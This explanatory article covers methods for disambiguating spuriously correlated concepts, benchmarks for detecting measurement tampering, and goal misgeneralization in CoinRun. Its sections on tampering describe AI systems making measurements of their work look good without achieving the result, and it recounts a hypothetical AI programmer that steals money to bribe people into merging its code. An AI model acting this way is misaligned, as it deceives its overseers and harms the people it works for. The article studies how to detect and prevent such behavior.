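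Images A, D and E have no effect on the loss this time. The selection is meant to exclude A and E, because both concepts label them the same way. D-BAT's loss would push the heads apart on them too. D is a disagreement input that ACE missed, but ACE may select it later as the heads become more distinct. ACE repeats the selection for every batch, and it raises the lower bound from zero during training so that the heads separate on the clearest cases first. When the bound was 0.5 and the true mix rate was low, raising the bound gradually improved the results substantially.

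In ordinary self-training, a model treats its confident guesses, called pseudo-labels, as correct labels. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) warns that a spurious correlation can make those guesses wrong, and that training then spreads the errors. ACE does not use pseudo-labels as guesses at the correct label. When the two concepts really disagree on an input, one of its two pseudo-labels must be wrong, whichever concept was intended.

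Splitting the bound evenly works poorly if one disagreement group is much larger than the other. In the Waterbirds target data, 40% of the images belong to one group and 10% to the other. An even split of a 0.5 bound would put 25% in each group, so ACE would have to train the heads to disagree on many images where they should agree. For such datasets, Daniels and colleagues pool the groups and select the most likely disagreements of either kind. Pooling worked better on the three unbalanced datasets they tried, and the even split worked better on the three balanced ones.

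### Two heads without names

Because they consider the intended concept underspecified, Daniels and colleagues score ACE on how well its heads match all the concepts:

total error = Σᵢ P(head i's answer differs from the label under concept π(i))

The sum runs over the heads, the probability is over target inputs, and π pairs each head with a concept. They describe π as "unknown" and find it by oracle selection in their tests.

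Suppose both heads are perfect and the mix rate is 0.25. The correct matching gives a total error of 0, while the wrong one gives each head an error of 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Computing these errors requires the true labels, so a user who has the same two heads but not those labels cannot tell which matching is right.

The total error also stays the same if the intended concept and its rival trade places. A pair of heads with no errors would be a perfect result whether someone wanted a smile detector or a word detector. As an alternative to using a few target labels to choose a head, Daniels and colleagues suggest keeping both and using their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

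### What each loss assumes about the target data

A loss function is a *proper* scoring rule if the correct answer gets the lowest possible loss. For these methods, the correct answer is a set of classifiers that match the concepts exactly. Daniels and colleagues prove when this holds for each method with two concepts:

- DivDis's loss is proper only if the concepts are independent on the target data.
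- D-BAT's is proper only if they disagree on every target input.
- ACE's is proper only if the lower bound for each disagreement group is no higher than the group's true share.

The losses on unlabeled data below show the size of the effect for two heads that have learned the right concepts and are 99% sure of every answer. In this example, half of the images are "happy" under each concept, and the two disagreement groups are equally large. The lowest possible loss in every column is 0, but the columns use different scales, so losses can only be compared within a column.

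| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound of 0.1 | ACE, bound of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At a mix rate of 0.1, ACE with a bound of 0.5 heavily penalizes the right answer because it mostly selects inputs on which the heads should agree. With a valid bound, the small remaining loss comes only from the heads predicting with 99% confidence instead of 100%.

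For DivDis, the mix rate that makes the concepts independent depends on how common each label is. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of "yes" under the two concepts, it is

r* = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

The mix rate that independence requires is 0.5 when either concept is evenly split, but neither hair color nor gender is evenly split in the celebrity portraits. In the version with a mix rate of 0.5, independence would require 0.59. The version with a mix rate of 0.75 has different label shares, and independence requires 0.75, so DivDis's independence assumption holds there.

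All of these conditions are about how the concepts are related on the target data. They have no bearing on which concept was intended. Exchanging the two heads leaves DivDis's loss and D-BAT's agreement loss unchanged, and ACE's too if its groups have the same bound. (In measurement tampering, the subject of the next section, the task itself rules out one of the two groups and so breaks the symmetry.)

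Wrong classifiers may also minimize a proper loss. Ordinary training on the source labels is proper because the right concepts fit those labels perfectly, but two copies of the text classifier fit them perfectly too. ACE's pooled loss has a similar problem. If one head learns "smiling and HAPPY" and the other learns "smiling or HAPPY", they disagree on all images where face and word conflict, and only on those. The pooled loss is then zero when both heads output probabilities of 0 or 1, though neither head has learned to classify expressions or text. The version with separate groups penalizes this pair because the heads always disagree in the same direction, which leaves one group empty.

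### Boundaries in sparse regions

Because pseudo-labels are all-or-nothing, ACE's loss rewards each head for being certain about the selected inputs. A classifier is least certain near its boundary, so training moves the boundary away from those inputs and towards regions with few of them, which is how ACE applies low-density separation. Daniels and colleagues support the assumption that human concepts have boundaries in such regions with the natural abstractions hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth. It says, roughly, that the structure of the world leads many different kinds of learner to similar concepts.

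The square from *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* shows how the assumption can help. On that square, DivDis sometimes found a diagonal line, a compromise between "right half" and "bottom half". If the points formed a tight cluster in the middle of each quarter, the diagonal would cut through two clusters, while the boundaries of the two intended halves would cut through none. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a square with clusters like these, which satisfies the assumption by construction. In the earlier version, Lee and colleagues spread the points evenly over each quarter.

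The natural abstractions hypothesis doesn't favor smiles over words, just as it doesn't favor tanks over sunshine. If tighter clusters counted as more natural, printed words would probably win, because two copies of HAPPY look more alike than two smiles do. The hypothesis could still help when only one of the rivals is a concept that people use. For example, it would favor "sunny" over a rule that reverses "sunny" whenever the picture has the grain of a new camera. But in HappyFaces and most of the other datasets used to test these methods, researchers deliberately picked two concepts that people would recognize.

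Sparse boundaries also cause problems for D-BAT. When neither concept is much simpler than the other, ordinary training tends to place the boundary as far as possible from the labeled examples, which can put it through the disagreement inputs. D-BAT's first model then learns a mixture of the two concepts, and its second model learns to contradict that mixture. ACE trains both heads together, so it doesn't rely on the first head having learned one concept unmixed with the other.

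### Results across mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six completely correlated datasets: the clustered square, two kinds of dominoes, Waterbirds, celebrity portraits, and sentence pairs from the MultiNLI language dataset. In the sentence task, the intended concept is whether one sentence contradicts the other, and the rival is whether a negation word such as "not" appears. They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1, used the true test labels to match heads to concepts, and compared accuracy on both concepts with that of ordinary training.

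ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1 and got worse as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, in line with the theory. It is more surprising that ACE got worse with the low bound, because a bound of 0.1 is valid at all of these mix rates if it is valid for each group. A valid bound that is far too low still leaves most of the disagreement inputs unused, which may be why ACE performed worse.

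D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to the datasets on which neither concept is clearly simpler, but D-BAT was also trained at a disadvantage. Each of its models had half as many passes through the data as the other methods, and half the batch size. Daniels and colleagues also had no principled way to tune the weight on disagreement without target labels. They set it between 0.1 and 0.3 on five of the six datasets, although they write that D-BAT's inventors had found values of 0.0001 to 0.01 effective.

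DivDis did better on the intended concepts than on their rivals in two datasets, recognizing birds more accurately than backgrounds and hair color more accurately than gender. Daniels and colleagues call this notable because both generalizations are "equally valid" and ordinary training favors the rivals, but they don't explain it.

The paper gives exact figures for the ordinary version of Waterbirds, in which about 5% of the source images break the correlation. One test trained both heads on bird labels, and the other trained one head on bird labels and one on background labels. The figures are percentages, and "worst group" means worst-group accuracy on birds.

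| Method | Bird labels only: bird | Background | Worst group | Both labels: bird | Background | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 | – | – | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 50.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 66.9 |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 54.3 |
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 75.6 |

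With bird labels only, ACE with a bound of 0.5 and DivDis perform similarly on birds, and the margins of error for their worst-group figures overlap (2.3 points for ACE and 8.1 for DivDis). On backgrounds, ACE leads by almost 18 points. That lead would greatly help a user who wanted to recognize backgrounds, but would do little for one who only wanted to recognize birds. ACE is meant for situations in which nobody has told the system which of the two the user wants.

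The exceptions in the source data are labeled correctly by bird, which helps a head that learns birds but gives a head that learns backgrounds the wrong labels. ACE with the higher bound still learned backgrounds well.

Labels for both concepts remove most of the ambiguity, because they give each head its own concept to learn. D-BAT's accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, probably because its first model now learned the background cleanly, so the second had a clear concept to disagree with. The other methods improved on backgrounds but hardly changed on birds. With these labels, the user also knows which head is which, because an annotator has in effect named the heads before training. ACE otherwise lacks this information.

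### Choosing a training run without target labels

Researchers have to decide how long to train and how to weight each part of the loss before anyone chooses between the two heads. As with DivDis, accuracy on held-out source data is a poor guide to these settings when the correlation is complete.

Daniels and colleagues instead use the whole ACE loss, computed on held-out labeled source examples and held-out unlabeled target inputs. Across training runs, this loss correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the target data. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate. Source loss alone was misleading for ACE, since a lower source loss went with worse performance on the target data.

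This is an advantage over tuning on target labels, but the accuracy is measured on both concepts, after an oracle has matched them to the heads. Suppose one training run on HappyFaces produces two text classifiers and another produces an expression classifier and a text classifier. If the bound is valid, the ACE loss should be much lower for the second run, so the researcher can select that run without seeing any target labels. But the researcher can't use the loss to choose between that run's two heads.

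The lower bound on the mix rate is harder to set. Daniels and colleagues propose trying a range of bounds and watching the loss on held-out data. The loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise, and the user would take the highest bound before the rise. In tests on four image datasets, the signal was very strong for the two kinds of dominoes and moderately strong for Waterbirds and the portraits. But the researchers used the true mix rates and test results to help choose the threshold for what counts as a rise, and they haven't shown that it carries over to other datasets. The procedure also requires many training runs.

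They list ACE's sensitivity to this bound as one of its two fundamental limitations. The other is that heads can satisfy the loss by disagreeing about something irrelevant, as long as they still fit the source labels. They suggest making source and target data look more alike to the network, which would remove some irrelevant differences. They also suggest using out-of-distribution detection to estimate the mix rate, but warn that it must not flag inputs that are merely unfamiliar.

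The version of ACE with separate groups would have a further problem with more than two concepts. F concepts give 2^F − 2 disagreement groups, one for each combination of answers that isn't unanimous, so two concepts give 2 groups and six give 62. With the batches of 64 unlabeled images used in the image experiments, a bound of 0.5 spread evenly over 62 groups comes to about half an image per group. The algorithm rounds this down to zero, so it would select nothing. Pooling the groups or using larger batches would avoid this, but Daniels and colleagues trained only two heads in all their experiments, and Armstrong's pairs of digits have hundreds of features that fit.

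## Measurement tampering: when the task says which way the concepts differ

On HappyFaces, a person has to say which of the two classifiers they want. Some tasks don't require this, because people know in advance how the intended concept can differ from the alternative.

A correct computer program passes every valid test, but an incorrect program may pass them all too. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The concepts "correct" and "passes every test" therefore differ only on incorrect programs that pass every test.

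*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets with this structure. The paper was motivated by concern about AI systems that make the measurements of their work look good without achieving the result. Each example has a good or bad outcome and several measurements, each positive or negative. On *trusted* examples, which people understand well, the measurements always match the outcome. On *untrusted* examples, every measurement may be positive even though the outcome was bad.

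The trusted examples are the source data, and the untrusted ones are the target data. The intended concept is "the outcome was good", and its rival is "every measurement is positive". The two concepts are completely correlated on the source data.

One dataset consists of programs and their tests. In another, Diamond in a Vault, each input is a short piece of code that may remove a diamond from a vault, and three checks measure what is left. For Generated Stories, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target. GPT-4 also judged whether the system would meet the target and what an auditor would find in each of three checks. In the last dataset, the task is to determine whether a text meets a given condition.

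### The empty cell

These are the proportions in the untrusted training data for Diamond in a Vault, scaled to 1,000 examples:

| | Every measurement positive | At least one measurement negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome good** | 400 | almost none |
| **Outcome bad** | 100 | 500 |

Roger and colleagues call the 400 examples "real positives" and the 100 "fake positives". The fake positives are the disagreement inputs, so the mix rate is about 0.1.

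Suppose two trained heads disagree on an untrusted example, and nobody knows which head learned which concept. If the head that answers "good" had learned the outcome, the example would have a good outcome and a negative measurement, but no example has that combination. So the head that answers "bad" must have learned the outcome.

This doesn't work for HappyFaces, where both of the mixed cells contain images. Each classifier sometimes answers "happy" when the other doesn't, so the direction of a disagreement doesn't show which classifier is which.

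Daniels and colleagues based ACE's training on the assumption that a good outcome never produces a bad measurement, which makes the intended concept the stricter of the two. The training therefore selected only inputs that the first head would classify as "bad" and the second as "good", rather than disagreements in both directions. The first head is meant to learn the outcome from the start, and swapping the heads would raise the loss. Nobody has to label an untrusted example.

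### How well it worked

The benchmark's score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for telling real positives from fake ones. This is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting as half. If two real positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two fake ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the real one is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A classifier that had learned only "every measurement is positive" would give all four the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5. One that ranked every fake positive above every real one would get 0.

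Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, using eight random seeds. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives, and ACE's lower bound on the mix rate was 0.1. They compared the two methods with two simple baselines and with probing for evidence of tampering, the strongest method from the original benchmark.

Probing did best on both datasets, with an AUROC of 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of probing on Diamond in a Vault, and was further behind on Generated Stories but still far ahead of the baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories. One possible reason is that DivDis assumes the concepts are independent. With the proportions in the table, independent concepts would disagree on half of the inputs, but these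 concepts disagree on only a tenth.

(The original benchmark reported about 0.95 and 0.86 for probing. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the underlying networks explain the gap, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.)

Probing uses the measurements on untrusted examples, which ACE's loss ignores. Sometimes these measurements conflict, with one positive and another negative. Probing trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on a network's internal features to separate untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples. It then uses the probe to look for fake positives, where the measurements don't conflict. This assumes that conflicting measurements are a sign of tampering and that successful tampering produces similar features in the network. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful against a system that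 tampers without ever leaving conflicting measurements.

Conflicting measurements are sometimes only weak evidence of tampering. In the dataset of programs, an ordinary mistake can cause a program to pass some tests and fail others. Roger and colleagues found that none of their methods beat the simplest baselines on this dataset, but they attribute this mainly to the networks, which were poor at predicting both the test results and whether a program was correct. On the dataset about text conditions, which also lacks strong evidence of tampering, probing did notably better than the simple baselines.

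The untrusted measurements provide another way to tell two heads apart. They are labels for the rival concept, so a user can check which head predicts them and keep the other one. This requires no assumption about the direction of disagreement, but it works only if there are exactly two concepts and each head has learned a different one.

ACE may have benefited from these measurements indirectly. The benchmark's probing methods start from a language model trained to predict the measurements on both trusted and untrusted examples. Daniels and colleagues also trained such models. If ACE started from one of them, the untrusted measurements helped shape its features, even though its loss treated the untrusted examples as unlabeled.

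A high AUROC also doesn't provide a cutoff between "good" and "bad". Roger and colleagues set one without labels on Diamond in a Vault by modeling the scores of the untrusted positives as a mixture of two bell curves and taking the lower curve to be the fake positives. Cutoffs meant to let through 5% of the fake positives let through 3.8% with one method and 3.5% with another.

### When a good outcome looks bad

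Real sensors break, and a broken sensor can report failure when the outcome was good. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a 2023 post by the benchmark's creators, sets this problem aside by assuming that the measurements are sufficient as long as nobody tampers with them. But the original paper says only that a good outcome "almost always" comes with positive measurements.

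An exception could arise in the program dataset. GPT-4 wrote many of the reference solutions that the researchers used to compute the expected test results. They put GPT-4's error rate below 5%, but a test based on a wrong solution could reject a correct program.

Daniels and colleagues justify using one direction of disagreement by saying that the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. That may be true of the AI system in Generated Stories, but some of the untrusted stories deliberately include outsiders who try to make it look as though the system missed its target, whether or not it did.

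A few false failures shouldn't cause ACE to confuse the heads. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 untrusted examples are fake positives, and that ACE selects the 100 examples most likely to be "bad" to the first head and "good" to the second. If both heads have learned their concepts perfectly and are 99% sure of every answer, ACE's loss on the untrusted data is:

| Good outcomes with a negative measurement | First head learned the outcome | First head learned the measurements |
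|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 4.62 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 2.78 |
| 100 or more | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 40 false failures, the swapped heads disagree in the required direction on only 40 examples, so ACE has to fill the other 60 places with examples on which they agree. With 100 false failures, both arrangements have the same loss, so ACE could mistakenly train the first head to predict the measurements.

The benchmark includes only examples on which every measurement is positive, so its score doesn't measure how well a method handles false failures. Roger and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training pushes AI systems towards actions that make the measurements positive. If a correct program looks wrong and gets a low reward, the system learns to write programs that are correct and also look correct, which does little harm. Rewarding an incorrect program that looks correct is worse. This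 reasoning applies to training an AI system, but not to a factory that throws away good parts because of a faulty gauge.

### A third concept

The direction of disagreement is enough to choose between two concepts, but may not be enough to choose among more. In the benchmark's program dataset, the trusted programs have at most four lines and the untrusted ones are longer. "Passes every test and has at most four lines" therefore fits all the trusted labels. So does "a reviewer would believe it is correct", if reviewers are always right about short programs.

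Suppose 1,000 untrusted programs have the same proportions as before, and a reviewer notices half of the incorrect programs that pass every test:

| Concept | Correct programs accepted, of 400 | Incorrect programs accepted, of 100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 400 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Is correct | 400 | 0 | 1 |
| A reviewer would believe it is correct | 400 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Passes every test and has at most four lines | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

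A program that fails a test doesn't satisfy any of these concepts. The last three are stricter than "passes every test", so each differs from it in the expected direction. With a bound of 0.1, ACE's loss would penalize the reviewer concept, which differs from the test results on only 50 programs, but not the four-line concept, which differs on 500. A good bound can therefore exclude a concept that is too lenient, but not one that is too strict.

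Daniels and colleagues recognize part of this problem. The untrusted examples in this benchmark are harder than the trusted ones throughout, which the researchers say may lead the heads to disagree on examples where the outcome and the measurements agree.

The reviewer concept is a particular concern for language models. Roger and colleagues expect that a model asked directly whether a diamond is present would tend to answer with what people would think, at least in cases too hard for people to judge. Human-written text contains many examples of human opinion, but none in which the right answer required more than human understanding.

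The benchmark deliberately leaves another ambiguity unresolved. Sometimes the diamond is still in the vault, but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. In these cases, "the diamond is there" is true, but "nobody tampered with the measurements" can be false. Roger and colleagues removed these cases, which made up about half of the generated data, from the Diamond in a Vault validation set because a classifier for either concept could be used to discourage tampering. A high score on that set therefore doesn't show which of the two concepts a classifier has learned.

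Classifiers learned unintended concepts in some of the benchmark's experiments. On Generated Stories, probes trained only on trusted examples had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. In another version of the stories, the researchers added a passage stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probing method that had otherwise worked best failed on this version. The researchers think the probe may have learned "the auditor would find evidence" instead of "there was tampering", which give different answers when tampering succeeds. Training the entire network instead of just a probe worked much better, with some versions reaching an AUROC of 0.9 to 0.95.

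Treating unusual examples as suspect would require another assumption, because a real positive can also look unlike anything in the trusted data. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, 2025) tested many detectors that use a model's internal features to find inputs that differ substantially from its training environment. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

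*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) studies the related problem of getting a language model to separate true statements from false ones without labels for the task. Some of its methods place the statements on a scale but don't determine which end means "true". The researchers used oracle selection, choosing the end that gave the higher AUROC. In measurement tampering, the assumption about direction can replace the oracle.

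But the scale may measure something other than truth. In one test, the statements differed in both factual accuracy and political leaning, and the prompt specified which one to classify. Most methods detected political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. Combining several predictors, in the hope that at least one tracked the right concept, only partly helped.

The assumption about direction also has to come from someone who understands the task. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, by the tampering benchmark's creators, says they have no precise definition of measurement tampering that would settle whether a given dataset has the right structure. The argument is close to logic for a program and its tests, since a correct program must pass a valid test, but for an auditor and a bank account it depends on who might want to hide a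 profit.

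## CoinRun: one human answer, or none

The direction of disagreement doesn't help in CoinRun, a simple platform game in the style of Mario. The player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Once the coin is elsewhere, a player can achieve either goal without the other.

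CoinRun also involves an agent instead of a classifier. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function still fits the definition of a concept because it labels each moment of play as rewarded or not.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) describes agents that were trained on CoinRun with the coin at the right end of the level, then tested with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

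The training rewards fit more than two goals. Each agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall that ends each level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently learned "go right" and the critic something closer to "reach the wall".

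In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. They call this misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines, since the rewards fit collecting yellow things equally well.

The simplest remedy for CoinRun is to reward the agent for coins in other places. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses an automated adversary to find such levels by searching for high regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the most any agent could have earned on that level. If a mouse in a maze always runs to the corner, its regret is high wherever the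 cheese is somewhere else, so it gets more training on those mazes. In the paper's tests, methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed too.

Both remedies need an environment that gives the right reward once the goals diverge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as an assumption. If the reward were for reaching the corner, the same adversary would train the mouse to ignore the cheese.

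### Two pictures

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to do without such rewards. They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Their own agent started on the same kind of levels, where it recorded whether each situation earned a reward. It then explored 50 new levels with the coin placed randomly, moving mainly right and saving images from the first 50 time steps of each. This gave it at most 2,500 unlabeled moments of play.

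ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. Aligned AI had not yet published how ACE works. To choose between the candidates, a person looks at two pictures, each showing a situation that one candidate scores highly, and picks the picture that shows the intended goal. The agent then trained for 100,000 time steps on levels where the coin had been moved, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

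Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent, which had no human answer and maximized the average of the two candidates. For comparison, they included a policy that picks at random among three moves, all of them to the right. These are the results on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

| Agent | Human answers used | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 0 | 55.50% |
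| Standard agent | 0 | 59.13% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 0 | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 1 | 71.70% |

Random moves to the right collect almost as many coins by accident as the standard agent, which scored 59.13%. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The agent with the chosen reward went back for the coin in the same situation.

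Detection with averaging added 6.29 percentage points to the standard agent's score, and the human answer added another 6.28. The answer was therefore worth about 3,140 coins over the 50,000 levels, or half of the total gain. (The paper's "more than four-fold improvement" compares how far each agent beat the random policy. The share of coins collected rose by about a fifth.)

With 50,000 levels, the luck of which levels came up can explain only a few tenths of a point. The larger uncertainty is how much the scores would change if the researchers trained the agents again, which they don't report. Part of the gain over the standard agent may also come from practice on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent never had. Even with the right reward selected, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. It may have lacked skill, or the selected reward may have only approximated "get the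 coin". The paper doesn't separate these explanations.

### Whether the answer was reward information

The paper's abstract says the agent "uses no new reward information in the new environment". The main text says the human choice supplies a "single bit of information" about which reward is correct.

The abstract is defensible because reward information in reinforcement learning usually means the number that an environment returns after each move. The new levels never returned one during exploration or practice. The person gave one answer and didn't play the game, score any of the agent's moves or label the 2,500 moments. By contrast, moving the coin in 2% of 100,000 training levels would mean 2,000 levels with informative rewards. A single answer is a different kind of supervision, and the paper can fairly advertise how little the method needs.

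But the answer also gave new information about the reward, because it changed which reward function the agent had reason to maximize. It determined the reward for every situation in which the coin is not at the right-hand end, and those situations occur only in the new levels.

The abstract's statement is true without qualification for the prudent agent's 65.42%, but for the better agent's 71.70% it is true only if "reward information" means a signal from the game. The caption of the paper's chart is more precise and describes the better agent as having "one bit of human feedback".

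The figure of one bit also depends on how the question was set up. An answer that picks between two equally likely options carries exactly one bit. If the agent had started 90% sure of "go right", the answer would have carried 0.47 bits on average. If "reach the wall" had been a third, equally likely option, the person would have had to supply log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The pictures would also have needed more care, because a character standing at the right-hand wall illustrates both "go right" and "reach the wall".

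### Acting without a choice

The prudent agent shows that a system can sometimes act usefully without identifying the intended goal. CoinRun suits this approach well because each candidate reward can be earned only once. An agent that has reached the right-hand end has nothing more to gain there and can still earn the reward for the coin, so the best plan under the average of the candidates is to do both. The prudent agent lost 6.28 points, which is roughly how much pursuing two goals lowers the score in this game when only one matters.

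Whether an agent can both reach the end of the level and get the coin depends on the rules. As Langosco and colleagues describe the game, touching the coin ends the level. To get both rewards, an agent would have to run to the end first and then come back for the coin, with more chances to meet a monster on the way.

Averaging works less well when rewards have no upper limit. Armstrong's example in the AXRP interview is an AI system trained on videos of happy people, which fit both "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people". Suppose that the system has 100 units of resources, and that one unit makes either one person happy or ten videos. Armstrong suggests a more conservative mix, the sum of the logarithms of the rewards:

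| Units spent on people | Happy people | Videos | Average reward | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | −∞ |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 275 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 900 | 455 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | −∞ |

The average is highest when the system makes only videos, because they take fewer resources to make than happy people do. The sum of logs is highest when resources are split evenly, and this would still be true if one unit of resources made a million videos. Logarithms have diminishing returns, so the first few happy people add a lot to the sum, and the best mix always includes some of both. Armstrong notes that human preferences also tend to have diminishing returns, which makes them easier to combine.

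With ten candidates of this kind, however, the sum of logs would give each one, including the intended one, a tenth of the system's resources. A method that generates many irrelevant candidates would therefore waste most of those resources.

Neither mix works when the candidate goals are direct opposites. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, gave the example of a person who wants a high bank balance. Under one candidate goal, the person always wants it high. Under another, they want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. After the switch, the two rewards are R and −R, and their average is zero whatever the system does. The sum of logs isn't defined for negative rewards. Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 makes them R and 1 − R, and the sum of their logs is highest at R = 0.5, so the system would aim for a mediocre balance that isn't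 the best outcome under either goal.

Armstrong agreed that conservative combination doesn't really work for strictly antagonistic values, calling it "more a placeholder than a full method". In Armstrong's view, a goal of making paperclips combines easily with human flourishing because a world can have plenty of both, while a goal that counts extreme suffering as good does not.

For the bank balance, Armstrong would dismiss the reversed candidate unless something in the person's behavior hinted at it. There is no more reason to expect a preference to reverse than to double, and averaging over all such oddities mostly cancels them out. For example, R, −R and 2R average to two-thirds of R, which still favors a high balance. But the result depends on which oddities are included and how they are weighted. Filan suggested that this amounts to a prior over concepts, and Armstrong then named two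 possible sources for it, complexity and people's preferences about their own preferences.

Combining two goals can cause harm even when they are compatible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI programmer that people trained to write useful code, but whose actual goal is to get them to click "merge", the button that accepts its work. It eventually steals money to bribe them. A system that averaged the two goals could write excellent code and also pay the bribes. Pursuing the wrong goal at all causes the harm, and the goal of writing useful code would not prevent it.

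A system can avoid this by acting only where its candidates agree and deferring to people elsewhere. Shah and colleagues warn that this may be too cautious if every candidate has to agree. If the system weighs the candidates by probability instead, its behavior may depend heavily on the chosen prior. In CoinRun, an agent that required full agreement could do little on its own once the coins had moved.

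### Armstrong's case for an automatic choice

A footnote to the "single bit" sentence says that the agent will ultimately be able to make this selection itself, "but that is for subsequent papers". In the AXRP interview a year earlier, Armstrong had likewise called asking a person "more of a practical stopgap", which suits systems much less intelligent than people and will ultimately stop working. Armstrong complained that many people think the project relies on it. In Armstrong's view, one of the bigger challenges is having the right candidate at all, and most of the problem is solved once a system is hesitating between videos of happy people and actual happy people.

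CoinRun partly supports this. Given the right two candidates, a person chose between them with one glance at two pictures, which was easy because the person already knew the answer. An agent choosing for itself would need another reason to prefer "get the coin". It couldn't find one by experiment, because the new levels give no reward for touching the coin or for running to the end.

The interview mentions several possible sources for such a reason. The most familiar is simplicity, but in CoinRun it would probably favor the wrong candidate, since agents learn "go right" unless something prevents it. Armstrong also doesn't want to rely too much on simplicity.

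Another approach is a formal definition of wireheading that would let a system rule out goals such as "make videos of happy people". Armstrong put the odds that a good enough formula exists at 40%, and acknowledged that adding one would mean using the programmer's own value judgment. Such a formula wouldn't settle CoinRun, because neither candidate goal involves tampering with a reward signal.

The most ambitious source is what people want their preferences to be like, including what they would say if asked. An agent that knew why people put coins in video games could probably guess that the coin was the goal. Using this source requires extensive knowledge of people and an assumption about how their statements and behavior relate to what they want. The assumption is needed because, as Armstrong noted, observations alone don't determine anyone's values.

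The 2025 paper on ACE, which Armstrong co-wrote, did not supply the promised method and still left the choice to labeled target data.

### When to ask, and what

If a person is going to answer, the agent has to ask at a useful moment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. A standard agent could request help at any step, and a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, then chose the move. In one group of methods, the agent requested help when it was unsure which move to make. This improved the results, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin.

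Requesting help at random moments worked better than these methods and about as well as the best alternative, which looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal features. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came before the mistake.

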